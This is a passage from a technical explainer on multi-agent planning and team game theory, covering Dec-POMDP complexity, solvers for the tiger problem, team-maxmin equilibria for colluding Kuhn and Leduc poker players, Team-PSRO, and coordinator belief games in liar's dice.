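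The team can incur fewer message penalties by agreeing on what silence means. If Cara speaks only when she hears the tiger on the left, Dan can interpret silence as "right", and the team incurs the penalty only half the time. A planner has to consider such conventions as well as which doors to open. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the original problem, with no messages, is the case in which the penalty is infinite.

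### Why no fast method can exist

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning for two silent agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Here a solution is a joint policy, which may be exponentially long. P and NEXP are proven to be different, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. If NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

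The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can fill a square grid under rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the simpler version of the proof, from the conference paper, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team scores 0 if the two tiles obey the rules and −1 if they break one.

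Neither agent knows which square the other received, so to be sure of scoring 0, they must have agreed beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole grid. If they could talk, they would only need two tiles that fit their two squares. For a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, revealing the positions takes just 40 steps, but the agents' policies must cover more than a million squares.

The state records only whether the two squares are the same or adjacent, and whether the first is the corner where the puzzle prescribes a particular tile, because recording the squares themselves would make the model too large. The journal version of the proof shows that the problem is just as hard when the two agents' observations together always reveal the state, so the difficulty can come entirely from dividing the information between them. Oliehoek and Amato cite a proof that finding a policy within a fixed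 error of the optimum is also NEXP-complete.

Researchers who study card games often report a lower complexity class because they describe the problem as a game tree, which lists every sequence of events separately. The tiger model consists of about 130 numbers, and changing the horizon changes only one of them. Its game tree for ten steps would contain more than 900 trillion sequences of joint actions and sounds, even without counting the tiger's movements.

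A policy assigns at most one action to each position in the tree, so it is never longer than the tree. A computer can therefore check a proposed policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which places the problem in NP. Using the tree as input makes the input exponentially longer, so the same amount of work is smaller relative to the input, but planning is no faster in practice.

### Building plans backwards and discarding bad ones

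Dynamic programming starts with the last step and works towards the first. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a version for Dec-POMDPs by Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004). In the tiger problem, it proceeds as follows:

1. List each agent's plans for the last step. There are three, one for each action.
2. Build every two-step plan by choosing a first action and one of the last-step plans to follow each sound. This gives 3 × 3² = 27 plans per agent.
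3. Discard any plan that an agent would never need, whatever the tiger's position and the teammate's plan might be. A linear program can test this.
4. Repeat the test for both agents until neither loses any more plans, because discarding one of Dan's plans may make one of Cara's useless.
5. Use the remaining plans to build three-step plans, and continue back to the first step.
6. Evaluate all remaining pairs of plans from the actual starting position and choose the best.

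Many of the 27 two-step plans start by opening a door, after which the next sound carries no information. If such a plan then responds differently to the two sounds, its expected reward is the average of two plans that ignore the sound, so at least one of those does at least as well. The 12 plans that respond differently can therefore be dropped, which leaves 15. At the next stage, each agent has 3 × 15² = 675 plans instead of 2,187, and the team has 455,625 pairs instead of 4,782,969.

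Pruning reduces the number of plans but does not stop it from growing. Without further pruning, 675 three-step plans would produce nearly 1.4 million four-step plans for each agent. Pruning must also keep any plan that would be useful in some imaginable situation, even if good play would never lead there.

Memory-bounded dynamic programming gives up this guarantee and keeps only a fixed number of plans at each stage. It chooses plans that do well in situations that simple trial policies reach. If it keeps ten plans per agent, it builds only 3 × 10² = 300 new ones at each stage, so its running time grows linearly with the horizon.

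The number of possible observations remains a problem. In another common test, two robots push boxes, and each has four actions and five observations. Keeping ten plans per robot produces 4 × 10^5 = 400,000 new plans for each, or 160 billion pairs. One extension therefore considers only the most likely observations.

### A coordinator who issues prescriptions

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed a different approach in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all team members share. She gives each member a prescription, which assigns an action to each piece of private information the member might hold. She needs prescriptions because the right door for Cara to open depends on sounds that only Cara has heard.

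*Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) describes the coordinator's belief as a probability for every combination of the state and the members' private information. The coordinator uses this belief to choose a prescription for each member, who looks up in it the action for what they have seen. If anything then becomes common knowledge, the coordinator uses it to update the belief.

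The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the actions are prescriptions. The team does not need a real coordinator, because every member can do the same calculations from the common information.

In the tiger problem, nothing new becomes common knowledge during play. After one round of listening, the coordinator considers eight combinations of the tiger's position and the two sounds. For example, she assigns a probability of 0.36 to the combination in which the tiger is on the left and both teammates heard it there. She never learns which combination is true, but she can calculate how each prescription would change the probabilities.

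At the first step, neither teammate has any private information, so each has three possible prescriptions. At the second, each has heard one of two sounds, so each has 3² = 9 prescriptions. At the third, each has one of four possible histories, so each has 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions. The team therefore has 9, 81 and 6,561 joint prescriptions at the three steps. The product of these numbers is 4,782,969, the number of joint policies for three steps.

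The exponential growth is now in the choices at each step instead of in complete policies. The coordinator can still save work when different prescriptions lead to the same belief, because she solves the rest of the problem only once. She saves far more if the team shares some of its information. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that earlier researchers had used related methods for special cases, such as teams that share information after a delay. The table shows how much such sharing would help Cara and Dan at the fourth step.

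| What the teammates share | Private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Everything, one step late | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| Everything, two steps late | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| Nothing | 8 | 6,561 | 43,046,721 |

With a fixed delay, these numbers stop growing once the game is longer than the delay. If nothing is shared, each further step squares the number of joint prescriptions. In general, a team of n members, each with m actions and k possible pieces of private information, has m^(nk) joint prescriptions. If members can communicate freely, k falls to 1, which leaves the m^n joint actions. The same idea extends to two opposing teams, as in Liar's dice, and to neural networks that work with public beliefs, as in Hanabi.

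### How far the solvers get

In 2007, exact algorithms could barely solve the tiger problem for four steps. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) reports solving the four-step case in 72 seconds, while the only earlier method that could solve it needed a few hours. Newer solvers can find good policies for 100 steps but rarely prove them optimal.

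Another family of methods builds policies forwards from the first step. Multi-agent A* gives each unfinished policy an optimistic estimate of its value, for example by assuming that the agents can talk freely from then on. If this estimate is below the value of a complete policy already found, the algorithm discards the unfinished one. The estimate must never be too low, or the algorithm might discard the best policy.

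*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) makes this search faster by letting agents remember only their last few observations. An agent that remembers three sounds has at most eight situations to distinguish at any step, however long the game lasts. The algorithm also merges remembered sequences that differ only in their older observations, if those observations don't affect what the agent can conclude.

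Koops and colleagues also calculated upper limits by assuming that the agents learn the true state from time to time. These limits are loose for the tiger problem, where the best policy earns 170.9 over 100 steps and the limit is 206.4. For the box-pushing robots, the policy's reward is within 1% of the limit over 100 steps, a horizon more than ten times as long as exact solvers could handle.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) returns to a central planner but has it choose one agent's prescription at a time. The agents still act simultaneously, and choosing Cara's prescription before considering Dan's doesn't make the joint plan any worse. Given an estimate of the value of the rest of the game, the planner can also choose the best action for each of an agent's private histories separately. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, it therefore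 compares 8 × 3 = 24 options for an agent instead of 6,561 prescriptions.

Each planning step now takes polynomial time instead of doubly exponential time, but there are twice as many steps for two agents and n times as many for n agents. The time is also polynomial only in the size of the planner's belief, which can itself grow exponentially as private histories accumulate.

On every two-agent problem tested, this method matched or beat the version that chooses all prescriptions at once, using one processor core and a limit of one hour. Two standard methods in which the agents learn separately did much worse on the tiger problem, scoring −165 and −185 over 100 steps. That is not much better than the −200 that Cara and Dan would get by always listening.

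| Horizon | Value reached in the tiger problem | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | 5.19 (proved optimal) |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.80 (proved optimal) |
| 10 | 15.18 | – |
| 20 | 30.37 | – |
| 40 | 67.09 | – |
| 50 | 81.0 (better policies exist) | 101.3 |
| 100 | 170.91 | 206.4 |

Some solvers handle much larger problems by restricting the kind of uncertainty they allow. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers problems in which the effects of actions and the observations are not random, as in many models of robot navigation. Its solver builds on the alternating search by Nair and colleagues and was tested on problems with up to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. The tiger problem falls outside this class, even though it has only two states and two observations, because the sounds are unreliable.

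## Two poker players colluding against a third

In poker, Cara and Dan have both private information, which they lacked in matching pennies, and an opponent, which they lacked in the tiger problem. Each player holds a card that the others cannot see, and Otto will exploit anything he can predict.

*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card from a deck with no repeated ranks. The players then take turns to check, which means passing, or to bet one more chip. Once someone bets, the other two must each call, by adding a chip, or fold and give up the pot. The highest card among those who haven't folded wins. The betting can go in 13 ways, because either all three players check or one of them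 bets and the other two each call or fold.

Cara and Dan agree to share their winnings, so only their combined result matters to them. Together they win whatever Otto loses. They may plan before the deal but cannot talk during the hand. Dan can learn about Cara's card only from her bets, which Otto also sees.

Leduc hold'em is a larger test game. The deck has three cards of each rank. After a first round of betting, the dealer turns one card face up, and a second round follows with bigger bets. A player whose card matches the face-up card wins. Otherwise, the highest card wins.

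### A plan in an envelope

In a TMECor, the team draws a joint plan at random, using the probabilities that give it the best possible expected result. Each plan specifies what Cara and Dan will each do with every card after every sequence of bets. Otto may know all the plans and their probabilities, but not which plan the team drew.

The draw happens before the deal, so it cannot depend on the cards. The plans contain no randomness, but this doesn't put the team at a disadvantage. If Dan wanted to flip a private coin during play, the team could instead write one envelope for heads and another for tails.

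### What a secret code is worth

The signalling game of Carminati and colleagues shows how much such a draw can add. Cara sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit, then Dan and Otto both guess what she saw. The team scores 1 if Dan is right and Otto is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose first that Cara and Dan have no shared randomness. Otto knows how often Cara lies, so after each announcement he can work out the probability q that the true bit is 1. Let d be the probability that Dan guesses 1 after that announcement. If Otto guesses 0, the team wins only if the bit is 1 and Dan guesses 1, which has probability qd. If Otto guesses 1, the team wins with probability (1 − q)(1 − d).

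These are the two expressions from matching pennies, so they cannot both exceed 1/4. Otto picks the guess that gives the smaller one, so the team wins at most a quarter of its games. Cara and Dan can win a quarter by announcing and guessing at random, so the value is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. An honest announcement would be worse, because Otto would repeat it and the team would lose every game.

With shared randomness, the secret code needs two envelopes, each chosen with probability 1/2. In the first, Cara tells the truth and Dan repeats what she says. In the second, she lies and he reverses it. Dan is then always right and Otto is right half the time, so the value is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The team cannot do better, even with a private conversation, because Otto can always guess by flipping a coin.

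Bets can carry the same kind of code. Carminati and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees the bets but no cards. In a game with four cards, she might prescribe that Cara bet with a 3 or 4 and check with a 1 or 2. If Cara checks, Dan can rule out the two high cards. Otto sees the same check, but he doesn't know which prescription was in the envelope.

Signalling with a bet also puts chips at risk. For four-card Kuhn poker with Otto acting second, Farina and colleagues ran a 15-hour computer search for strategies without shared randomness, and the best they found guarantee 0.0237 chips per hand. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact value with shared randomness as 0.0265. The true difference may be even smaller, because the 15-hour search ended without a proof that its strategies were optimal.

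The order of play matters more than the code. If Otto acts first, the colluders win 0.0379 chips per hand, but if he acts last, they lose 0.0417 even with the best possible plan.

### From joint plans to endings

Each player can face four betting situations with each card and has two actions in each. With k cards, Cara and Dan therefore have 2^(8k) joint plans. Many of these plans differ only in situations that a player's own earlier action rules out.

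Suppose Cara acts first and Dan second. With a given card, Cara can bet at once, or check and choose between calling and folding in each of three later situations, so she has 1 + 2^3 = 9 plans. Dan can call or fold if Cara bets. If she checks, he can bet, or check and choose between calling and folding in each of two later situations. He therefore has 2 × (1 + 2^2) = 10 plans per card. With k possible cards, the team has 9^k × 10^k = 90^k joint plans.

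| Cards | Possible endings | Joint plans | Distinct joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | about 17 million | 729,000 |
| 4 | 312 | about 4.3 billion | about 66 million |
| 12 | 17,160 | about 8 × 10^28 | about 3 × 10^23 |

The team's average score depends only on how often the game reaches each ending, so the team does not need to track a separate probability for every plan. For each ending, we can add up the probabilities of all the envelopes in which both Cara's and Dan's instructions lead towards it. The ending's contribution to the average score is this total multiplied by the probability of the deal, the probability that Otto plays his part in reaching that ending, and the payoff. In the twelve-card game, 17,160 such totals replace about 3 × 10^23 probabilities. For the secret code in the signalling game, the total is 1/2 for every ending in which Dan guesses correctly and 0 for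 every other.

Not every list of totals comes from a set of envelopes. For a single player who forgets nothing, we can test a list by checking that the probability of reaching each decision equals the sum of the probabilities of the actions taken there. This gives one equation for each information set. A team's totals can satisfy all such equations even when no set of envelopes could produce them.

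For example, suppose Cara and Dan each hold a high or a low card and must each bet or check without seeing what the other does. They want to make the same choice unless both cards are high, in which case they want to make different choices. Two endings satisfy this rule in every deal, and if each has a total of 1/2, the totals for each deal add up to 1. Each player then bets half the time whatever the two cards are, so neither seems to be using information they don't have.

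Yet no envelopes can produce these totals. Each envelope fixes what Cara and Dan each do with a low card and with a high card. If their actions match in the three deals that include a low card, all four actions are the same, so they also match when both cards are high. Every envelope therefore breaks the rule in at least one of the four deals, and so does every mixture of envelopes.

Extra constraints can exclude such cases, but their number may grow exponentially with the size of the game, and no one knows a complete list that works for all games. Farina and colleagues (2020) point out that the simple tests are enough for some games, including Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from their hands to win prizes. A linear program can therefore find a TMECor for Goofspiel in polynomial time. Neither Kuhn nor Leduc poker meets their condition for such games.

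### Why a few envelopes are enough

A team may have a huge number of joint plans, but it never needs to use many of them. This is easiest to show in a one-shot game, where a joint plan is a joint action. If the opponent has k actions, the team has an optimal mixed strategy that uses at most k joint actions.

Suppose an optimal mixture uses r joint actions, where r is greater than k. Consider small changes to their probabilities that add up to zero and change the team's average score by the same amount, c, against each of the opponent's k actions. These conditions give k + 1 linear equations in r + 1 unknowns, which are the r changes and c. Setting every unknown to zero solves the equations, and there are more unknowns than equations, so there must also be a solution in which some probabilities change.

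If c were positive, a small step in that direction would raise the team's guarantee, which is impossible because the mixture was already optimal. If c were negative, a small step in the opposite direction would do the same. So c is zero, and the team can keep shifting the probabilities without affecting its score until one of them reaches zero, which removes a joint action from the mixture. It can repeat this until only k joint actions remain.

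In matching pennies with ten faces, four teammates have 10,000 joint actions but need only ten of them. Celli and Gatti extend the result to sequential games, where the number needed is at most the number of the opponent's sequences. A sequence is a list of the actions a player takes to reach some point in the game, including the empty list at the start. Otto has 97 sequences in twelve-card Kuhn poker, so the team needs at most 97 envelopes. The hard part is choosing them from 3 × 10^23 possibilities.

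### Adding one plan at a time

Celli and Gatti's answer is column generation, which builds the list of envelopes as it goes:

1. Assume that Otto chooses at random whenever he acts.
2. Find the joint plan that scores highest against this strategy and put it on the list.
3. Solve a smaller game in which the team can mix only the listed plans but Otto can use any strategy. A linear program gives the team's best mixture, its guarantee v, and a strategy for Otto that holds every listed plan to v or less.
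4. Search all joint plans for one that scores more than v against Otto's new strategy. If there is one, add it and return to step 3. If not, stop.

When the algorithm stops, the team's mixture guarantees v, because Otto could use any of his strategies in the smaller game. No other mixture can guarantee more, because Otto has a strategy that holds every joint plan to at most v. In matching pennies, column generation could stop at a poor equilibrium because it added each teammate's best response separately. Here it adds best responses for the whole team, so this cannot happen.

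In the signalling game, the algorithm finds the secret code in two rounds. The honest plan is a best response to an Otto who guesses at random, so the algorithm adds it to the list. Otto responds by repeating Cara's announcement. The team's best response is then for Cara to lie and Dan to reverse what she says, which wins every time. With both plans on the list, the linear program gives each a probability of 1/2, and none of the other 14 joint plans can improve on the value of 0.

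Most of the work is finding the best joint plan. Once Otto's strategy is fixed, he is effectively part of the environment, so Cara and Dan face the same kind of problem as they did with the tiger. Celli and Gatti solve it with an integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ending has an unknown x, which is 1 if the joint plan leads towards that ending and 0 otherwise. Each teammate also has an unknown for every sequence, showing whether that player's plan includes it.

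The program maximises the sum, over all endings, of x times the payoff times the probability that the deal and Otto's strategy allow that ending. Each teammate's unknowns must describe a valid plan. x cannot exceed the unknown for either teammate's sequence, so it can be 1 only if both play towards that ending. A constant is added to every payoff beforehand so that none is negative. Otherwise the program could leave a bad ending out of the sum by setting its x to 0.

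The whole-number requirement makes the program hard to solve. If fractions were allowed, Cara and Dan could each pick either of two actions with probability 1/2, and x could be 1/2 for all four combinations. These values of x add up to 2, but the probabilities of the four combinations can't add up to more than 1.

Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard, and so is approximating it well. Celli and Gatti prove that if a game tree is 3h moves deep, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than (7/8)^h of the best score unless P = NP. For a tree 15 moves deep, this limit is about half the best score.

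In practice, their algorithm did better than this suggests. It solved random three-player games with more than 2,000 endings within an hour, whereas listing every joint plan in advance was already impractical for games five moves deep. Teams that could talk freely were still much easier to plan for, and an hour was enough for games with more than 16,000 endings.

### Faster searches

Farina and colleagues (2018) proposed an alternative called fictitious team-play. They replace the team with a single player who first secretly draws a complete plan for Cara and then plays Dan's part, knowing what she will do. This player forgets nothing, so standard methods for two-player zero-sum games apply. In each round, the team finds its best response to the average of Otto's past strategies, and Otto then finds his best response to the team's average. The two averages approach an equilibrium, and the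 team's average approaches a TMECor.

The integer program needs whole-number variables only for Cara's sequences, because Dan can randomise once her plan is fixed. For twelve-card Kuhn poker, it has 97 of these variables instead of one for each of the 17,160 endings. If the team has more than two players, the opening draw has to fix a plan for all but one of them.

With seven cards, column generation took 2 hours and 50 minutes to find the exact solution. Fictitious team-play came within 1% in six and a half minutes. In Leduc hold'em with three ranks, fictitious team-play reached 1% in about an hour and a half, while column generation ran out of memory.

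However, these percentages are fractions of the difference between the team's best and worst possible payoffs, which is 6 chips in Kuhn poker. An error of 1% is 0.06 chips, more than twice what the colluders can win in the four-card game when Otto acts second. The 2020 paper used a stricter test, measuring the error against the value of the game. With Otto acting last in four-card Kuhn poker, fictitious team-play needed 38 minutes to come within 10% of that value and more than six hours to come within 1%.

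Farina and colleagues (2020) returned to column generation but changed the contents of each envelope. One teammate now follows a fixed plan while the other may randomise independently. The team can still achieve everything it could before, and one envelope can replace many of the old ones. The table shows the team's value, in chips per hand, when it may use only a few of these new envelopes.

| Game | Otto's position | One envelope | Two | Three | No limit |
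|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 12 cards | First | 0.0470 | 0.0655 | 0.0663 | 0.0664 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | Third | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0141 | −0.0140 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | Third | 0.1840 | 0.2448 | 0.2815 | 0.2926 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, two raises | First | 0.2449 | 0.7037 | 0.7975 | 0.8359 |

Two human colluders could memorise two or three envelopes, although each one covers every card and every sequence of bets. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second envelope, because shared randomness is useful only when there are at least two to choose between.

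The new algorithm saves time in three other ways. It starts with a list of plans from 1,000 rounds of simulated play instead of a single plan. When it looks for a new plan, it first solves a version of the problem that allows fractions, and solves the integer program only if the answer is not a valid plan. It also keeps any good plans that the solver finds along the way. With Otto acting third and a six-hour limit, the improvement was large.

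| Game | Endings | Column generation by Celli and Gatti | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 312 | 27 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 1,296 | 30 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 4,500 | more than 6 hours | 5 minutes |
| Leduc, 4 ranks | 16,908 | more than 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 17,160 | more than 6 hours | 17 seconds |

Twelve-card Kuhn poker and four-rank Leduc have almost the same number of endings, but Leduc took about 300 times as long to solve. Solving Leduc with fractions allowed rarely produced a valid plan, so the algorithm had to solve 638 integer programs, compared with 25 for Kuhn poker.

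*Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) addresses larger teams, such as forest patrols that have limited contact with each other while trying to stop illegal loggers. In their 2026 review of the field, Carminati and colleagues still describe column generation as the usual way to find a TMECor. Their own method works with the coordinator's beliefs instead of a list of plans, and it is much faster when the teammates' information differs only a little.

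### Learning the best response

In games much larger than these, computing even one exact best response is infeasible. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* that the best exact methods of the time could handle games with a few tens of thousands of endings. Their algorithm, Team-PSRO, keeps the structure of column generation but finds new plans through reinforcement learning. PSRO stands for policy-space response oracles, an earlier method for two-player games.

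Team-PSRO keeps a list of joint policies for each of two opposing teams. It plays every policy on one list against every policy on the other to estimate a table of average scores, then solves the game defined by the table to get a mixture of policies for each team. Each team then trains a new joint policy against the other team's mixture. Team-PSRO adds the new policies to the lists and repeats the process until neither team improves by more than a small amount.

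The teammates learn together through an algorithm called multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). They share one neural network, but each member's actions depend only on what that member has seen. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the team is doing and helps adjust the policies. The critic's input includes everyone's cards, which makes its estimates more reliable, but the team uses it only in training.

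If every best response is exact, the algorithm must eventually reach a TMECor, though in the worst case only after listing every joint plan. If every response is within ε of the best, the final result is also approximately optimal. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because training may miss an improvement that exists.

The signalling game shows how this could happen. Suppose the team's list contains only the honest plan, and Otto repeats whatever Cara announces. If Cara starts to lie while Dan still repeats her, both listeners are wrong and the team still loses. If Dan starts to reverse an honest announcement, he is wrong and Otto is right. The team does better only if both teammates change at once, and then it wins every game. A learner that never tries the two changes together would stop at a value of −1, although 0 is possible.

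The solution would also appear perfect, because Team-PSRO measures its progress by how much the newly trained policies gain against the current mixtures. This gain is a lower bound on how much an ideal opponent could gain, and the bound is less informative when the policies are poorly trained.

McAleer and colleagues also tried a version called Mix-and-Match, which can pair Cara's policy from one round with Dan's from another. After ten rounds, a team has 100 combinations instead of ten, with no extra training. In small games with exact best responses, Mix-and-Match needed fewer rounds but took longer overall because it had to evaluate so many pairs. In Kuhn poker, the exact version eventually stopped improving before it had fully converged.

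The large test was a football simulation in which each player could see its teammates, the ball and the three nearest opponents. Both versions of Team-PSRO beat ordinary self-play, in which two teams keep training against each other's latest policies, and Mix-and-Match did best. These results show that keeping a list of past policies helps, but not how close the winners were to a TMECor, because nobody could compute an exact best response in a game of that size.

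*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trains the teammates one after another, with a guarantee that the team's reward never falls from one update to the next. Even with that guarantee, Cara and Dan would stay stuck in the honest plan, because no change by just one of them helps. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) studies teams whose members differ and concludes that applying PSRO directly is infeasible in large team games.

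### Colluders who keep their own winnings

All these methods assume that Cara and Dan share their winnings equally or care only about the total. In *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, Zhang (2026) asks what happens if they don't. The example is a one-shot game in which the opponent has one action that is always best, so only the teammates' choices matter. Each teammate either dares or gives way.

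| Cara | Dan | Cara's payoff | Dan's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | Gives way | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Dares | Gives way | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Gives way | Dares | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Dares | Dares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who looks only at the total would tell both to give way. But each could then gain a point by daring, and if both dared, they would get nothing.

In Zhang's solution, the co-opetition equilibrium, the team still draws a joint action at random, but each teammate learns only their own part. The equilibrium requires that no teammate can gain by disobeying and that the opponent plays a best response. In the best such plan for the example, Cara and Dan both give way half the time, only Cara dares a quarter of the time, and only Dan dares the remaining quarter.

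If Cara is told to give way, the probability that Dan is too is 2/3. Giving way then earns her 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 on average, and daring also earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so she has no reason to disobey. If she is told to dare, she knows that Dan will give way, so she obeys. The teammates' total averages 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 if they randomise separately and neither can gain by changing alone. They must keep their instructions secret from each other, because if Cara knew that both had been told to give way, she would dare.

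Zhang proves that every finite game of this kind has a co-opetition equilibrium. Zhang also proves that finding one is PPAD-complete and that finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. But a linear program can find the team's best equilibrium in polynomial time for a class of zero-sum games that includes all those with identical payoffs.

Zhang also proves that the loss from ignoring the teammates' differences has no upper limit. The proof measures the loss in points, uses games with ever larger payoffs, and assumes that both teammates disobey at once. If only one disobeyed in the example, the total would fall from 12 to 9 instead of to 0. The results cover one-shot games, and Zhang leaves sequential games such as poker to future work.

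## Liar's dice between two teams

Otto played alone against the two colluding poker players. In liar's dice between two teams, each team has private information to combine and can do so only through bids that everyone hears.

Suppose Cara and Dan play against Otto and Petra, and the teams alternate turns. Each player secretly rolls a three-sided die. Cara opens with a bid about all four dice, such as "at least two 3s". Each later player must either make a higher bid or challenge the last one. After a challenge, everyone shows their dice. The bidder's team wins if the bid was true, and the challenger's team wins otherwise.

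A bid names a quantity from 1 to 4 and a face from 1 to 3, so there are 12 possible bids. The bids are ranked and each must be higher than the last, so each bidding history corresponds to a subset of the 12. This gives 2^12 = 4,096 histories, including the empty one before any bid. Every history except the empty one can also end in a challenge, which adds 4,095 endings. With 81 possible rolls and one starting position before the roll, the game tree has 81 × 8,191 + 1 = 663,472 positions.

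Only one player acts at a time, so the difficulty here is the number of joint strategies rather than the number of joint actions. Cara and Dan need an instruction for each face of the die after each bidding history, which gives them more than 10^1,300 joint strategies. Otto and Petra have a similar number.

As in the poker game, each team may draw a joint plan at random before play. In a TMECor between two teams, neither team can do better by changing the probabilities of its plans.

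### A team as one player who forgets

One person could play for both Cara and Dan by looking at Cara's die before making Cara's bid, then forgetting it and looking at Dan's die before making his. At every turn she knows exactly what the real teammate would know, so her pure strategies are the team's joint plans. Game theorists say such a player has imperfect recall.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Carminati and colleagues turn any forgetful player into a team by giving each of the player's information sets to a different teammate, who acts only there. A method for solving one kind of game therefore also solves the other.

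Forgetting also explains why shared randomness matters. Harold Kuhn proved that a player who forgets nothing can do as well by randomising at each decision as by drawing a complete plan in advance, because she remembers how her earlier random choices turned out. A forgetful player can't do as well this way because she lacks that memory. In matching pennies, she would forget how she had turned Cara's penny before turning Dan's, so randomising at each turn guarantees only the TME value of 1/4, while drawing a plan for both pennies beforehand guarantees the TMECor value of 1/2.

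Most fast algorithms for two-player zero-sum games require players who forget nothing. Carminati and colleagues therefore replace the forgetful player representing each team with a coordinator who remembers everything. As in the tiger problem, each coordinator knows only what the whole team knows in common and issues prescriptions.

In the tiger problem, a belief was a list of probabilities, but here it is only the set of positions the game could be in. The algorithm can't assign probabilities to those positions because the probabilities depend on the other team's strategy, which it has yet to find.

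### How a coordinator's belief changes

The signalling game, in which Cara announces a bit and Dan and Otto guess what she saw, is small enough to follow completely.

The construction first determines which positions a coordinator must treat as indistinguishable. It connects two positions at the same stage if some teammate might be unable to tell them apart, then or later. At Cara's turn, she can see whether the bit is 0 or 1, but Dan may not be able to tell after hearing her announcement, so the construction connects the two positions.

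After the announcement, there are four positions, one for each combination of the true bit and the announced bit. The construction connects positions with the same announcement, because Dan cannot tell them apart. It connects no others, because Dan hears the announcement and no teammate acts after him.

A belief is a set of positions that these connections join into one group. The coordinator updates it as follows:

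1. Find every information set that overlaps the current belief. At Cara's turn there are two, one for each bit.
2. Choose a prescription for these information sets. Cara has two possible announcements for each bit, so there are four prescriptions.
3. Remove every position that contradicts the prescription. If chance or an opponent acts instead, keep every possible result.
4. Split the remaining positions into connected groups. The whole team can tell which group contains the real position, and that group becomes the new belief.

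The table shows what the coordinator believes about the bit after each of Cara's four prescriptions.

| Prescription for Cara | Belief if she announces 0 | Belief if she announces 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the true bit | The bit is 0 | The bit is 1 |
| Announce the opposite bit | The bit is 1 | The bit is 0 |
| Always announce 0 | The bit is 0 or 1 | Cannot happen |
| Always announce 1 | Cannot happen | The bit is 0 or 1 |

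Dan then needs one guess for each belief that can arise. The first two prescriptions each leave four ways to instruct him, and the last two each leave two, for a total of 12 complete plans. The game has 16 joint plans, but some of them differ only in how Dan would answer an announcement that Cara never makes. Removing these duplicates leaves the same 12 plans.

Carminati and colleagues estimate how large this construction can become by counting the instructions that matter at a given point. Once Cara has announced 0, three instructions matter: what she announces if the bit is 0, what she announces if it is 1, and what Dan guesses after hearing 0. Each has two options, so there are 2^3 = 8 combinations. Their general bound is 3^3 = 27, because it also allows for the possibility that play never reaches the situation an instruction covers, which gives each instruction a third option.

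In liar's dice, the coordinator for Cara and Dan hears every bid but sees no dice, so at the start she must consider nine combinations of her teammates' dice. She chooses one of 12 opening bids for each of the three faces Cara's die might show, which gives her 12^3 = 1,728 possible prescriptions. Suppose she tells Cara to bid "at least one 1" with a 1 or a 2 and "at least one 3" with a 3. If Cara bids "at least one 1", the coordinator rules out a 3 on Cara's die, and six combinations remain. The coordinator for Otto and Petra hears the same bid but doesn't know the prescription, so she must still consider all nine.

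### The belief game

Carminati and colleagues combine the two coordinators' problems into a new game called the belief game. At each step, both coordinators submit prescriptions without seeing each other's. The player whose turn it is follows the relevant instruction, or chance acts if it is chance's turn. The coordinators then update their beliefs.

Each coordinator remembers all her earlier beliefs and prescriptions, so the coordinators are playing an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. Its solution is a TMECor of the original team game.

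The two games are equivalent because every joint plan corresponds to exactly one pure strategy of the coordinator. This correspondence requires only that the coordinator give Dan the same instruction in positions he cannot tell apart. That always holds, because if the coordinator's strategy can lead to two such positions, their shared information set connects them, so they belong to the same belief and receive the same instruction.

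A coordinator can sometimes also split a group of positions when her own plan rules some of them out. Suppose Dan might later confuse position A with B, or B with C, but never A with C. All three positions are in one group, but A and C are connected only through B. If the team's plan never leads to B, the coordinator can choose instructions for A and C separately.

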